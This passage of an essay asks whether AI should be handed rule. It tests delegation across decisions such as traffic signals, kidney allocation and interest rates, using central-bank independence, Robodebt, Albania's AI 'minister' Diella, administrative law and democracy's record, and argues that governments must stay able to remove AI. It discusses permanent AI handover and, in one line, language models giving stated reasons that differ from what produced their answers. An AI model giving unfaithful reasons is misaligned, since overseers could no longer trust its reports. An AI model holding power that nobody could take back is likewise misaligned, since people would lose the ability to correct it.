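Perhaps none of this matters if people would welcome AI rule. Lechterman cites a 2021 IE University survey that found considerable support for replacing some politicians with AI. Later American surveys asked about more drastic possibilities. They include Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) and a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 adults. Teslo (2026) published the poll's main results on 28 November in *Building an unpopular world*.

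| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2021 (Lechterman) | Replacing at least some politicians with AI | In favour: 51% of Europeans, over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans, 31% of Britons |
| Verasight, 30 July to 4 August 2025, 1,509 US adults | "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" Item: "AI dominating humans" | 69% at least somewhat concerned, 25% not at all |
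| Blue Rose Research, results from November 2026 (Teslo) | Whether humans should make all major decisions | 68% want this |
| Same survey | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |

The questions differ too much for these results to show that people have turned against AI government since 2021. Someone can want an AI to replace a few unpopular politicians and still want people to have the final say. "Concerned" also covers a wide range of feeling. In the Verasight survey, 41 per cent were very or extremely concerned about AI dominating humans, and another 28 per cent were somewhat concerned.

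The Blue Rose results are the most relevant to handover. Teslo emphasises that the survey described futures AI companies would regard as a success, so respondents weren't just rejecting a catastrophe. In the same survey, 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI, which is a problem for the proposal to hand over power gradually by giving AIs political rights.

Supporters of AI rule may blame this resistance on ignorance, as Plato did. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people who care only about performance tend to do this, and then try to overcome the resistance with better communication. People who care about legitimacy treat resistance as a sign that authorisation is missing, that the reasons are opaque, or that there is no real way to object. Both views could be partly right about the 59 per cent. Some may doubt that a superintelligent AI would be safe, and a good record might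 change their minds. Others may not want an AI to rule them however well it governs, so a better record wouldn't persuade them.

If opinion reversed and 90 per cent of people approved, a government would have good grounds for delegating many more decisions to AI. It would have to force the change on fewer people, and voters could confirm or withdraw their approval at each election. Such support might not meet Estlund's test, which requires the arrangement to be acceptable to every qualified point of view, because the other 10 per cent might include reasonable objectors.

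People's approval of the AI would not justify making the arrangement permanent either. A couple's happiness on their wedding day is no reason to abolish divorce. If people continued to approve of the AI, they could keep renewing its powers, and they would lose very little by retaining the right to stop.

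## Apply the tests to particular public decisions

A city's traffic lights change thousands of times a day, while a country may decide whether to go to war once in a generation. Governments make both decisions, but an AI could build up a convincing record at only one of them. The five checks drawn from roads and clinics give very different results for different public decisions:

| Decision | Agreed goal? | Observable outcome? | Prompt feedback? | Many similar cases? | Independent judge? |
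|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing traffic signals | Mostly: short waits, few collisions | Yes, sensors record queues | Minutes to weeks | Yes, thousands of junctions | Yes, anyone can bring a stopwatch |
| Allocating donor kidneys | Only once people settle how to weigh need, benefit and waiting time | Mostly, but nobody sees how the patient passed over would have done | A year for early failures, ten or more for the rest | Yes, over 25,000 transplants a year in the US | Mostly, through hospitals and registries |
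| Setting interest rates under an inflation target | Yes, once a legislature sets the target | Yes, monthly inflation figures | One to two years | Few, and each depends on the last | Yes, if the statistics office is independent |
| Setting the tax system | No | Revenue yes, fairness no | Years | Few | Partly |
| Deciding on war or a constitution | No | Partly, since nobody sees the peace that might have been | Decades | Almost none | No |

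Even timing traffic signals involves value judgments. Suppose a new timing saves 1,000 drivers ten seconds each and makes 60 pedestrians wait an extra minute. Software that minimises total waiting will adopt it, because it saves 10,000 seconds and adds only 3,600. A council might still refuse, perhaps because many of the pedestrians are children walking to school. But it can set the software to count each pedestrian's minute three times, and see the result within a week.

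Kidney allocation needs a clearer division between setting the policy and applying it. The American public took years to settle the factors that decide who comes first, but patients must be ranked for a particular kidney within hours, and a computer already does this using a published formula. An AI that predicted survival better could improve the ranking, but it could also change the policy without anyone noticing. If the old predictions put nearly every patient's benefit between six and ten years, and the new ones range from three to fifteen, predicted benefit will decide many more cases, even though nobody voted to give it more weight.

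For the decisions at the bottom of the table, an AI could still estimate casualties or find contradictory clauses in a draft constitution, but it couldn't build up a record of deciding well. A constitution even determines who may judge it later. Interest rates, in the middle of the table, are the most useful case to study because many legislatures already let unelected experts set them.

### Why governments gave away interest rates

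The main argument for independent central banks is about keeping promises, and economists have put it in a simple model. Workers and firms agree wages for the coming year on the basis of the inflation they expect, πᵉ. The government then chooses actual inflation, π. Inflation is harmful, but if it turns out higher than people expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. The government's costs are

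½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where b measures how much it values the extra jobs. Once the wages are fixed, costs are lowest when π = b. But workers can see this coming, so they expect inflation of b and ask for wages to match. Nothing comes as a surprise, firms hire nobody extra, and the country is left with the inflation. If b is 4, it gets 4 per cent inflation and no more jobs than it would have had at zero.

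The government in this model is well informed and means well, but it fails because nobody believes it will resist the temptation to let inflation rise. Better forecasts wouldn't solve this problem, but it helps to give control of interest rates to officials whose job and reputation depend on low inflation, because people have more reason to believe them.

The economist Alan Blinder had recently been vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, when he wrote *Is Government Too Political?* (1997). He gives three reasons for the bank's independence: monetary policy is technical, its effects take a long time to appear, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit. He considers the first the least important. All three also apply to taxes, which Congress keeps for itself, and Blinder wonders why the same reasoning shouldn't apply beyond monetary policy.

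Blinder sketches an independent tax authority, though he doesn't quite advocate it. The president would appoint its heads for fixed terms and could remove them only for cause. The authority would have to publish its reasoning in detail. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to encourage things like saving and home ownership, and how to share the burden between rich and poor. The authority would work out the details, either under limited powers of its own or as a package that Congress accepted or rejected whole. Congress had already closed military bases this way, by letting a commission draw up the list and then voting on all of it at once.

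This is the familiar split in which citizens choose the ends and experts choose the means. Blinder saw that it is difficult to apply to tax rules, which create identifiable winners and losers. That attracts lobbyists, which is a reason to take the details away from politicians, but the details also involve judging who should win and lose, which is a reason not to. Blinder calls this "a genuine dilemma" and doesn't claim to resolve it.

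### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is much more cautious. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he sets out when a democracy may give power to an agency that politicians can't direct from day to day. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences about it are reasonably stable, and a major social cost is at stake.
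3. Politicians have trouble committing themselves to a settled policy.
4. The agency's tools should work, and there are outside experts who can assess it.
5. The agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power.
6. The legislature is able to oversee both the agency and the arrangement itself.
7. Society can offer the kind of esteem that makes officials want to stick to their goal.

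Expertise isn't on the list of reasons to delegate. Experts can publish their advice and let politicians decide, as Tucker explains in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. If knowing more were an AI's only advantage, his reasoning would support making it an adviser.

Tucker also replies to Blinder that nearly every part of government has trouble keeping its promises, so if that were enough to justify delegation, politicians could delegate almost everything. Condition 5 prevents this. Hardly anyone campaigns for high and volatile inflation, but people disagree bitterly about taxes and the environment. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet reach a related conclusion with a formal model, in which an agency does better when policymakers' wishes differ a lot from society's, because a narrow mandate restricts later bargaining. The legislature does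 better when that difference is small compared with the disagreement between factions. Factions disagree a great deal about taxes, so the choice there depends on how much one thinks politicians' wishes differ from the public's.

Tucker's conditions overlap with the checklist on agreed goals, outcomes that outsiders can monitor, and independent judges. But they differ on slow feedback, which counts against a task in the checklist but is one of the best reasons to delegate for Blinder. These views are compatible because slow feedback creates two problems. It tempts elected politicians to be impatient, and it makes it hard to tell whether their replacement is any good. A patient central bank solves the first problem but not the second. An AI would need both patience and a record that people could check.

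Condition 5 catches cases that the checklist misses. Software could draw electoral districts to be as compact as possible, and anyone could score thousands of its maps for compactness the same afternoon. But a compact map might still give one party a majority for a decade.

Condition 7 is the hardest to apply to an AI. Tucker expects central bankers to keep inflation low partly because they would be ashamed to fail in public. An AI has no career to protect, and might in principle keep a commitment better than any banker, but that depends on who can change its instructions. If the finance minister can rewrite them the week before an election, investors will trust the AI no more than they trust the minister. But if nobody can rewrite them, the country can no longer change the policy. Changes to a central bank's instructions are possible but slow and public, and an AI would need a similar arrangement.

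Both authors insist that elected politicians should keep the ultimate power. "Delegated authority must be retrievable," Blinder writes. Congress can overturn a Federal Reserve decision or abolish the bank's independence by passing a law, though it had never done so when Blinder wrote. Retrieving power is harder in the euro area, where the European Central Bank's independence is part of a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change. Woolley (2008), in *The Politics of Monetary Policy*, reviewed research on the Federal Reserve and found that its legal independence hadn't ended monetary politics.

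Central banks are a good precedent for giving an AI a narrow task with a goal set by law, but not for ceding rule to it, since a legislature that can take back control of interest rates hasn't ceded that control.

### Debts that people didn't owe

Two governments did enormous harm by automating work at their benefits agencies. This work seems well suited to automation because the agencies apply written rules to huge numbers of cases.

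From July 2016 Australia used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave yearly totals. The software divided each total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The software would spread her A$13,000 over the whole year and flag A$500 of unreported income in each fortnight of her claim. The government would then send her a debt notice unless she could find her old payslips.

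Staff had investigated about 20,000 such cases a year, while the new system could start as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it.

The people who received the letters noticed first. Within six months they were comparing debts online and talking to journalists. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging didn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish rulings of that kind, and the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. It conceded only in November 2019, after more than three years of the scheme, when legal aid lawyers took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began,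 that averaging might not be lawful.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare-benefit cheats. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to help choose whose claims officials would examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the officials who reviewed the highest scores couldn't see the reasons for them. Officials could demand a whole year's benefit back over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted such demands until October 2019.

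In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised how officials had treated 232 families whose payments they had stopped in 2014. Most politicians took little notice until reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, two persistent members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents had uncovered much more. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

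Both systems were crude, and neither affair is evidence that today's AI would make the same mistakes. Robodebt relied on dividing a yearly income total by 26, and much of the Dutch harm came from a harsh law and the officials and judges who applied it. A current language model would immediately recognize that a yearly total doesn't show when somebody worked, and it could have requested the student's work dates.

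But better software would only have removed some of what went wrong. A capable AI would presumably have raised the same objection that the Australian lawyers raised in 2014, and the scheme went ahead despite theirs. Robodebt's own measure of success was money recovered, so it could look successful for years because each false debt that somebody paid counted as a saving. In both countries the agency made citizens prove their innocence, and the errors came to light mostly through people it didn't control. Anyone can now ask a language model whether an official letter makes sense, so the next such scheme might unravel in weeks, but citizens would still need a court that could order the agency to stop.

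### Ministers and advisers made of software

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI a title. Its "minister", Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people with government services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet and said it would make public tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Reuters.

The legal position is more modest. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports that the president's office said it had appointed only the prime minister, and that the second article of the decree gave him "a specific function". On that account, Rama holds the power and is responsible for Diella. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that the opposition still thought the decree seriously violated the constitution and said it would go to the Constitutional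 Court.

By August 2026 the Albanian government had said that Diella's decisions would be open to audit, but it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). In September Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

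On 17 November he announced a more definite role for Diella, which is to take part in every stage of procurement, from the documents that firms submit to the price ceiling and the evaluation of bids, according to Mapo's *Diella futet në çdo hallkë të tenderëve*. Taking part could mean anything from checking that a form is complete to choosing the winner, so it's unclear how much power Diella will have. The publicity is less restrained. Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a report for the public broadcaster, describes "Minister Diella" presenting the new system, and Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, announces that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join it.

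The agency that built Diella is under investigation for rigging tenders. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of favouring a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, and courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. According to IntelliNews, the suspect tenders don't include Diella's own development, and there had been no indictment as of August. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes the irony of the scandal coinciding with the anti-corruption minister's first anniversary.

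Who controls the software matters more than the irony. Anliker points out in a Swiss newspaper that the agency reports directly to the prime minister. If the government's own agency runs the AI that checks the government's purchases, there is no independent judge, however accurate the AI's calculations are. The AI would also depend on the tender documents people gave it. If a corrupt official wrote a specification that only one firm could meet, even an impartial evaluation would pick that firm.

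Procurement is otherwise a promising task for AI, because there are thousands of contracts to compare and software can spot when the same three companies take turns winning. Ceva (2026), in *Should an AI Minister Fight Corruption?*, recommends using Diella as a "sentinel" that flags suspicious bids, while named officials make the final decisions and answer for them. She worries that officials could otherwise say the computer decided. Corruption is hard to fight largely because nobody finds it, so her proposal keeps most of the benefit. But it assumes that the officials who receive the warnings want to act on them.

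AI advisers to other cabinets have even less formal power. In March 2023 Romania's prime minister introduced ION, an "honorary adviser" that was supposed to summarise what citizens were saying online. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026. An adviser doesn't have the final say, but a cabinet that always follows its adviser gives it a good deal of power in practice.

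### Borrowing rules from administrative law

Legislatures have long supervised agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, which governs such agencies. An agency and an AI raise the same two problems: the overseers know less than the body they oversee, and that body may pursue different goals.

The law deals with this partly by limiting what Congress may hand over. A statute has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and for "major questions" Congress must say very clearly that it means to delegate. The law also controls how agencies decide. They must consider the evidence and give their actual reasons, rather than a justification they thought of afterwards. They must let the public comment, partly because those affected often know things that the agency doesn't. Judges can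 check whether an agency did all this even when they couldn't have set the safe level of a chemical themselves.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. He asks when regulators and AI companies should let AI help govern AI, which is a narrower subject than government in general. For example, an AI might research and propose the threshold at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal.

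The rules apply well to some of the decisions in the table. "Keep average waits short, and never make a pedestrian wait more than 90 seconds" is an intelligible principle, but "Make taxes fair" isn't much of one. Going to war is a major question by any definition. Robodebt would have failed early, because its letters didn't properly explain the averaging and people had no chance to comment on the method before it produced their debts.

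The demand for actual reasons is harder to enforce. Researchers have found that language models sometimes give an explanation that differs from what produced the answer. Officials do the same. Caputo hopes tools for examining a model's workings could eventually give courts a better guarantee that the stated reasons are the actual ones than they get from human agencies. Until then, a judge can check whether an AI's argument for a decision is sound, but not whether the AI made the decision for that reason.

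The analogy with agencies is also limited, because Congress and the courts remain outside the agency. American courts require agencies to follow Congress's instructions, and Congress can amend those instructions. Administrative law therefore offers useful rules for delegating to an AI, but none for an AI that also replaces Congress and the courts.

### If each delegation is justified

Suppose a government applies all these rules properly. It lets an AI time the traffic signals, then rank kidney patients, then set interest rates, and after thirty years it has made a hundred such delegations, each of which passed its tests. A defender of AI rule could argue that AI now governs the country and that, because every step was justified, the result must be too.

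Whether it is safe to delegate a public decision to AI depends partly on how many others the government has already delegated, so examining each decision alone isn't enough. Similarly, a woman who owns all hundred shares in a company can sell 49 of them, one at a time, and still control it. When she sells the fiftieth, she loses her majority, although that share is no different from the others.

Trade-offs between departments can be lost when a separate AI advises each one. For example, a health AI might recommend closing a village clinic because patients do better at the large hospital in town, which is only 25 minutes away by bus. In the same month, a transport AI might recommend cutting the bus route because few people use it and the village has its own clinic. Each recommendation is correct as long as the other service stays, but together they would leave the village without a clinic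 or a bus to the hospital.

One AI in charge of both departments would notice the problem. But it would have to decide how much a clinic matters compared with a bus, and then how much health matters compared with defence or lower taxes. Cabinets and parliaments exist largely to make those choices. A hundred separate delegations, each with its own goal, don't include the power to weigh the goals against one another, so giving an AI that power would be a new and much larger delegation, which would fail Tucker's fifth condition.

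Delegating decisions to AI also weakens politicians' control of the agenda, though less visibly. Each delegation gives AI a question that somebody has already asked, such as how to cut hospital waiting times. But someone also has to notice that lonely old people are filling the hospitals and decide that this is a political problem. If AIs write the forecasts, sort the complaints and draft the options, they will largely determine which problems ministers hear about. This is a weakness of Blinder's single yes-or-no vote, because legislators have the final say but can only choose between the drafter's package and leaving things as they are.

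A government can also become less able to take services back from AI while Parliament keeps every legal right to do so. Suppose it has handed over a hundred services and can hire and train enough people to take back five a year. It could easily reclaim the traffic signals, but reclaiming all hundred services would take 20 years, and by then most people who remembered how to run the ones handed over first would have retired. If the hundred services share one model, a flaw in it could be a reason to take them all back in the same week.

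Something like this can happen without AI. Tucker observes that central banks are now involved in almost every function of government, from regulating banks to managing emergencies, and have become a third unelected power beside the judges and the generals. His rules for agencies with several jobs say that an agency should get a second job only if it is intrinsically connected to the first and combining the two produces materially better results. Each job should also have its own committee, with most members sitting on no other. The equivalent for AI would be to use different systems from different suppliers, each with one task, which costs more than using the best model for everything.

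The defender's one remaining good reply is that the accumulation would be harmless, and might be the best government anyone had ever had, if people could take back all hundred delegations and still set the agenda and made the trade-offs. That's true, but such a country wouldn't have ceded rule. The accumulation would amount to rule by AI only if people lost the ability to reverse it somewhere along the way, and none of the hundred tests would have justified that loss.

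Nobody may notice when a government loses the ability to take back a service it has delegated to AI, so the government would have to check. It could give every delegation an expiry date, so that renewing it required a vote. It could also have staff run one automated service by hand for a week each year and publish the results. If a hospital system couldn't get through the week, parliament should treat that service as one it can no longer take back, and be slower to approve the next delegation.

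## Put human government to the same tests

Governing differs from driving because people disagree about values, feedback is slow, there is no ground truth to check decisions against, and people's preferences can be influenced. These difficulties apply to human governments too. A parliament waits decades to learn whether it chose the right pension age, and it sets the school curriculum for the voters who will later judge it. A defender of AI rule can fairly ask why these difficulties should count against AI alone.

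In *Rule by AI*, Koenfucius (2026) asks why, if alignment were solved, AI should only advise politicians, whose biases and self-interest get in the way of good government. Premise 4 is only that AI governs better than people do. An AI with serious faults could meet that standard if human governments have worse ones, so it matters how well human governments perform.

### Famines and incomes

Sen (1999) claims in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famines mostly kill the very poor, so even after a failed harvest a government can prevent deaths by giving people paid work, which lets them buy food. A government that faces elections and hostile newspapers has a strong motive to do so. India's last famine was in 1943, under British rule. China was in many ways doing better economically than India,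 but nearly 30 million people died there in the famine of 1958–61. Its government left the policies responsible in place for three years, with no opposition party or free press to criticise them.

Many democracies are rich and would avoid famine under almost any government, so the useful evidence comes from poor democracies in bad years, such as India in 1973 and Botswana in the early 1980s. There are few such cases, and some are disputed. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) examines Sen's claim against the Bihar famine of 1966–67 in democratic India. Whether Bihar contradicts the claim largely depends on what counts as a "substantial" famine. Still, the contrast with China is hard to dismiss, and famine is one of Estlund's primary bads.

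Sen argues that elected ministers prevent famine because they fear losing their jobs. His explanation holds even if they know no more than dictators do. An AI might notice hunger sooner than any minister, but if people had ceded rule to it, they couldn't make it respond.

The evidence on incomes covers more countries but is harder to interpret, because dictatorships often fall during recessions and new democracies therefore tend to start in a slump they didn't cause. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, adjusting for each country's recent income and lasting characteristics. They estimated that 25 years after a country became democratic, its GDP per head was about 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Two other methods, one of which used the tendency of democracy to spread through a region in waves,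 gave estimates of 20 to 25 per cent.

A 20 per cent gain over 25 years averages about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. But Acemoglu told MIT News that the new democracies aren't appreciably richer after five or six years, so a country that reviewed democracy after one parliament would have seen no appreciable economic benefit.

Later estimates are smaller. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, allowed the effect to differ between countries and found an average gain of about 10 per cent. He also showed that dropping 3 to 7 per cent of the observations made the earlier estimate from regional waves statistically insignificant. Park, in *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth?*, argues that researchers have neglected a "democratic favor" channel, in which a country gains from how other countries treat democracies rather than from better government.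 Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that the democracies in the 2019 data were about four times as rich as the other countries, at $8,149 a head against $2,074. Adding 20 per cent to the lower figure gives only about $2,490.

Elected governments therefore seem to do somewhat better than unelected ones on income, and much better at avoiding famine. An AI could conceivably beat that record.

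### Sharks and voters

The best-known evidence that voters judge badly comes from four fatal shark attacks on the New Jersey coast in the summer of 1916, when three-quarters of the rooms in its resorts stood empty in high season. President Woodrow Wilson was seeking re-election that November. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, restate their finding that his vote fell by about 3 percentage points in the four affected counties, relative to the rest of the state. Wilson had no control over the attacks. If voters mistake luck for skill, elections become a worse way to choose leaders and hold them to account.

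*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (Fowler and Hall, 2016) checked this against all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. On average, the president's party lost about half a point in the county where an attack happened, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper also applied the New Jersey method to nearly 600 state elections without any shark attacks, comparing coastal counties with inland ones. A sound method would produce a statistically significant effect in about 5 per cent of these tests, but this one did so in 27 per cent, and in 32 per cent the apparent effect was as large as New Jersey's.

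Achen and Bartels answer that most shark attacks don't ruin a tourist season or lead people to blame the president, but the 1916 attacks did both. That is a good reply to the evidence from the 97 attacks, but their reply about the elections without sharks is less convincing. They say that coastal counties often vote differently from inland ones for familiar political reasons, which is why a 3-point gap in one election is weak evidence about sharks. Researchers still haven't settled the matter, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) re-examines it.

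Achen and Bartels also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters usually punished the party in power. But voters can do this without making a mistake. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) explains that events outside a leader's control can change what voters are able to learn about the leader. Suppose voters think there is a 60 per cent chance that the incumbent is competent and a 50 per cent chance that her challenger is. If nothing happens, they re-elect her. If there is a flood, the dykes hold 90 per cent of the time under a competent leader and 30 per cent under an incompetent one. When they fail, the chance that she is competent drops to

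(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18

and sensible voters replace her. This happens in about a third of floods (0.34). Floods therefore cost incumbents elections even though nobody blames them for the rain.

This doesn't excuse every error. In experiments, people have misjudged leaders' performance even when they had the information they needed and were paid to be accurate. An AI might well judge Wilson more fairly than New Jersey's voters did. But voters who are poor at judging small differences between leaders may still notice a large failure such as a famine.

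### Governing badly and being impossible to grade

People who point to slow feedback, contested values and the other difficulties may mean that AI would govern badly, or that nobody could show that it governs better than people do. The comparison with human government affects these two claims very differently.

This comparison considerably weakens the claim that AI would govern badly. Human governments face the same difficulties, and some manage fairly well, so the difficulties don't make good government impossible. An AI with more patience and a better memory might manage better. But some of the difficulties could be worse under AI. Sen reports that the fertility rate in the Indian state of Kerala fell to 1.7, below China's 1.9, without coercion. He thinks this happened in large part because people, especially literate women, discussed what big families did to women's lives. They changed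 one another's preferences, and a single AI that taught everyone might leave less room for that.

The comparison does nothing, however, to show that anyone could establish AI's superiority. Finding that human government is hard to grade makes the problem worse, because we have to grade both governments to compare them. If the errors in two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

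√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Eberhardt estimates that democracy raises incomes by 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 3.7 points in his fullest model. Suppose a future study found that AI rule raised incomes by 15 per cent over dictatorship, with a standard error of 5 points. AI rule would appear to beat democracy by 5 points, but that difference would have a standard error of about 6.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

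Even two centuries of data may be too little to show whether democracy makes countries richer. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, matched the real income history of each of about 180 countries from 1800 to 2015 with the political history of a randomly chosen country, which removed any real link between democracy and income. He then added an effect of known size and counted how often the standard method found it. Democracy had to make countries about 16 per cent richer for the method to find the effect 80 per cent of the time. If the true gain is 10 per cent, the method would miss it more than half the time. Researchers have published more than 1,100 cross-national studies of democracy's effects since 2000, and Doucette thinks many of them could detect only very large effects.

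Researchers studying AI rule would have less evidence than Acemoglu and colleagues had on democracy. They could learn from 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back, whereas countries that ceded rule to AI would not change back.

Opponents of AI rule face the same uncertainty. Nobody can establish that people would govern better than a very capable AI, so the lack of proof for premise 4 doesn't prove its opposite.

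### Who has to make the case

If neither humans nor AI can be shown to govern better, people still have to decide who should govern in the meantime. One answer is that whoever wants the change must justify it. Existing institutions have survived crises that nobody planned for, people have built their lives around them, and replacing them is disruptive even if the new ones are equally good. Sen thinks those who reject democracy must now justify doing so, because most of the world has come to regard it as generally right.

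But this is a recent development, as Sen says. Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971, and a presumption in favour of existing arrangements would have required them to justify the change. If an AI had ruled for fifty years, the same presumption would favour keeping it over restoring elections. Switching has real drawbacks, but they don't show which government is better.

Someone could instead put the burden of proof on the side with the worse record. Human rulers have started world wars and let millions starve. A hospital whose surgeon kept losing patients wouldn't demand conclusive proof before trying another surgeon. This is probably the most emotionally powerful argument for AI rule, and a good one for trying something new.

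However, AI has no record as a ruler, good or bad, and human rulers' records vary. The famines Sen lists happened under dictators or colonial governments, which the hungry couldn't vote out. Governments that people couldn't remove have the worse record, and an AI with final authority would be one of them. Defenders of AI rule can reply that Stalin and Mao had vices an AI needn't have, and that Singapore grew rich under what Sen calls a disciplinarian state. But we know only in hindsight that Singapore did well, and people would have to hand power to an AI before they knew how it would turn out.

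A third possibility is to put the burden on whichever choice is harder to undo. Suppose an AI would govern either 10 points a year better than people or 10 points a year worse, for a century. Citizens can cede rule permanently, or they can review the AI after ten years and keep or dismiss it. Say their review reaches the right verdict 70 per cent of the time. The expected totals over the century are:

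| Chance that the AI is better | Cede rule permanently | Follow the ten-year review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +180 |
| 70% | +400 | +400 |
| 90% | +800 | +620 |

When citizens start out unsure, even a mediocre review helps a lot, because it usually limits the damage from a bad AI to ten years. Ceding rule permanently does better only if they are more than 70 per cent confident at the start, that is, surer of the AI before it has ruled than the review could make them afterwards. Even then, they could keep the power to dismiss the AI and use it sensibly. In the bottom row, an unfavourable review would still leave the odds nearly four to one in the AI's favour, so they should keep the AI and would do as well as if they had ceded rule.

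The best objection is that keeping human rule can also cause permanent harm. If human government carried a 1 per cent risk each year of a war that ended civilisation, the risk over ten years of waiting would be almost 10 per cent. Someone who believed this, and also believed that only an AI that nobody could remove from power would end the risk, could reasonably conclude that waiting was more reckless. Both beliefs need evidence, and the second is especially hard to support. In most other circumstances, people who keep human rule this year can still hand power to an AI next year.

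I think this is the best of the three places to put the burden, because it doesn't depend on who is in power or on a record that AI doesn't have. It also applies to people, and counts against making a general president for life and against a constitutional clause that bans AI from government forever.

### Whether people can remove a bad ruler

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that Plato was wrong to ask who should rule, a question whose natural answer is the best or the wisest. Popper thought we should expect bad rulers and ask how to organise institutions so that such rulers can't do too much damage. In his view, the most important difference between governments is whether their people can remove them without bloodshed.

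Popper's test requires that people be able to dismiss their government. They don't have to identify the ideal replacement, and majorities don't have to be wise, so the test doesn't depend on Condorcet's theorem. It also doesn't require an agreed measure of good government, so it suits a situation where nobody can prove who governs best.

Achen and Bartels's work suggests that being able to remove rulers doesn't guarantee good government. If voters dismiss leaders over droughts, they will sometimes remove good leaders and keep bad ones, and leaders who expect this have less reason to govern well. But voters can re-elect a good government they dismissed by mistake, and if they couldn't vote out a terrible one, they might have to fight it.

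An AI government could pass the test. Suppose a country elected an AI for five years, with the power to run the ministries and propose laws. People would have to count the votes and command the police without relying on the AI. Critics would need newspapers and schools that it didn't run. The country would also need a replacement able to take over, and it couldn't be a copy of the same model, because voters would get the same ruler back. If all these conditions held, the AI would be as removable as a prime minister, however much power it had between elections.

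Full handover fails the test however well the AI governs. Teslo describes it as permanent, and Williams defines it as giving an AI ultimate control over the future of our species. Some of Alexander's milder versions might pass. President Claude would pass if voters could end its presidency. A Kemalist AI that could remove elected governments but that nobody could remove would fail, even if it intervened only once a century.

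A removable AI might not stay removable, which is the kind of instability that worries Mowshowitz. Voters might stop considering anyone else, and courts and rival parties couldn't be sure the AI would leave office until it had been voted out. A cautious country might therefore want to vote out a good AI once, early on, to make sure the AI could be removed.
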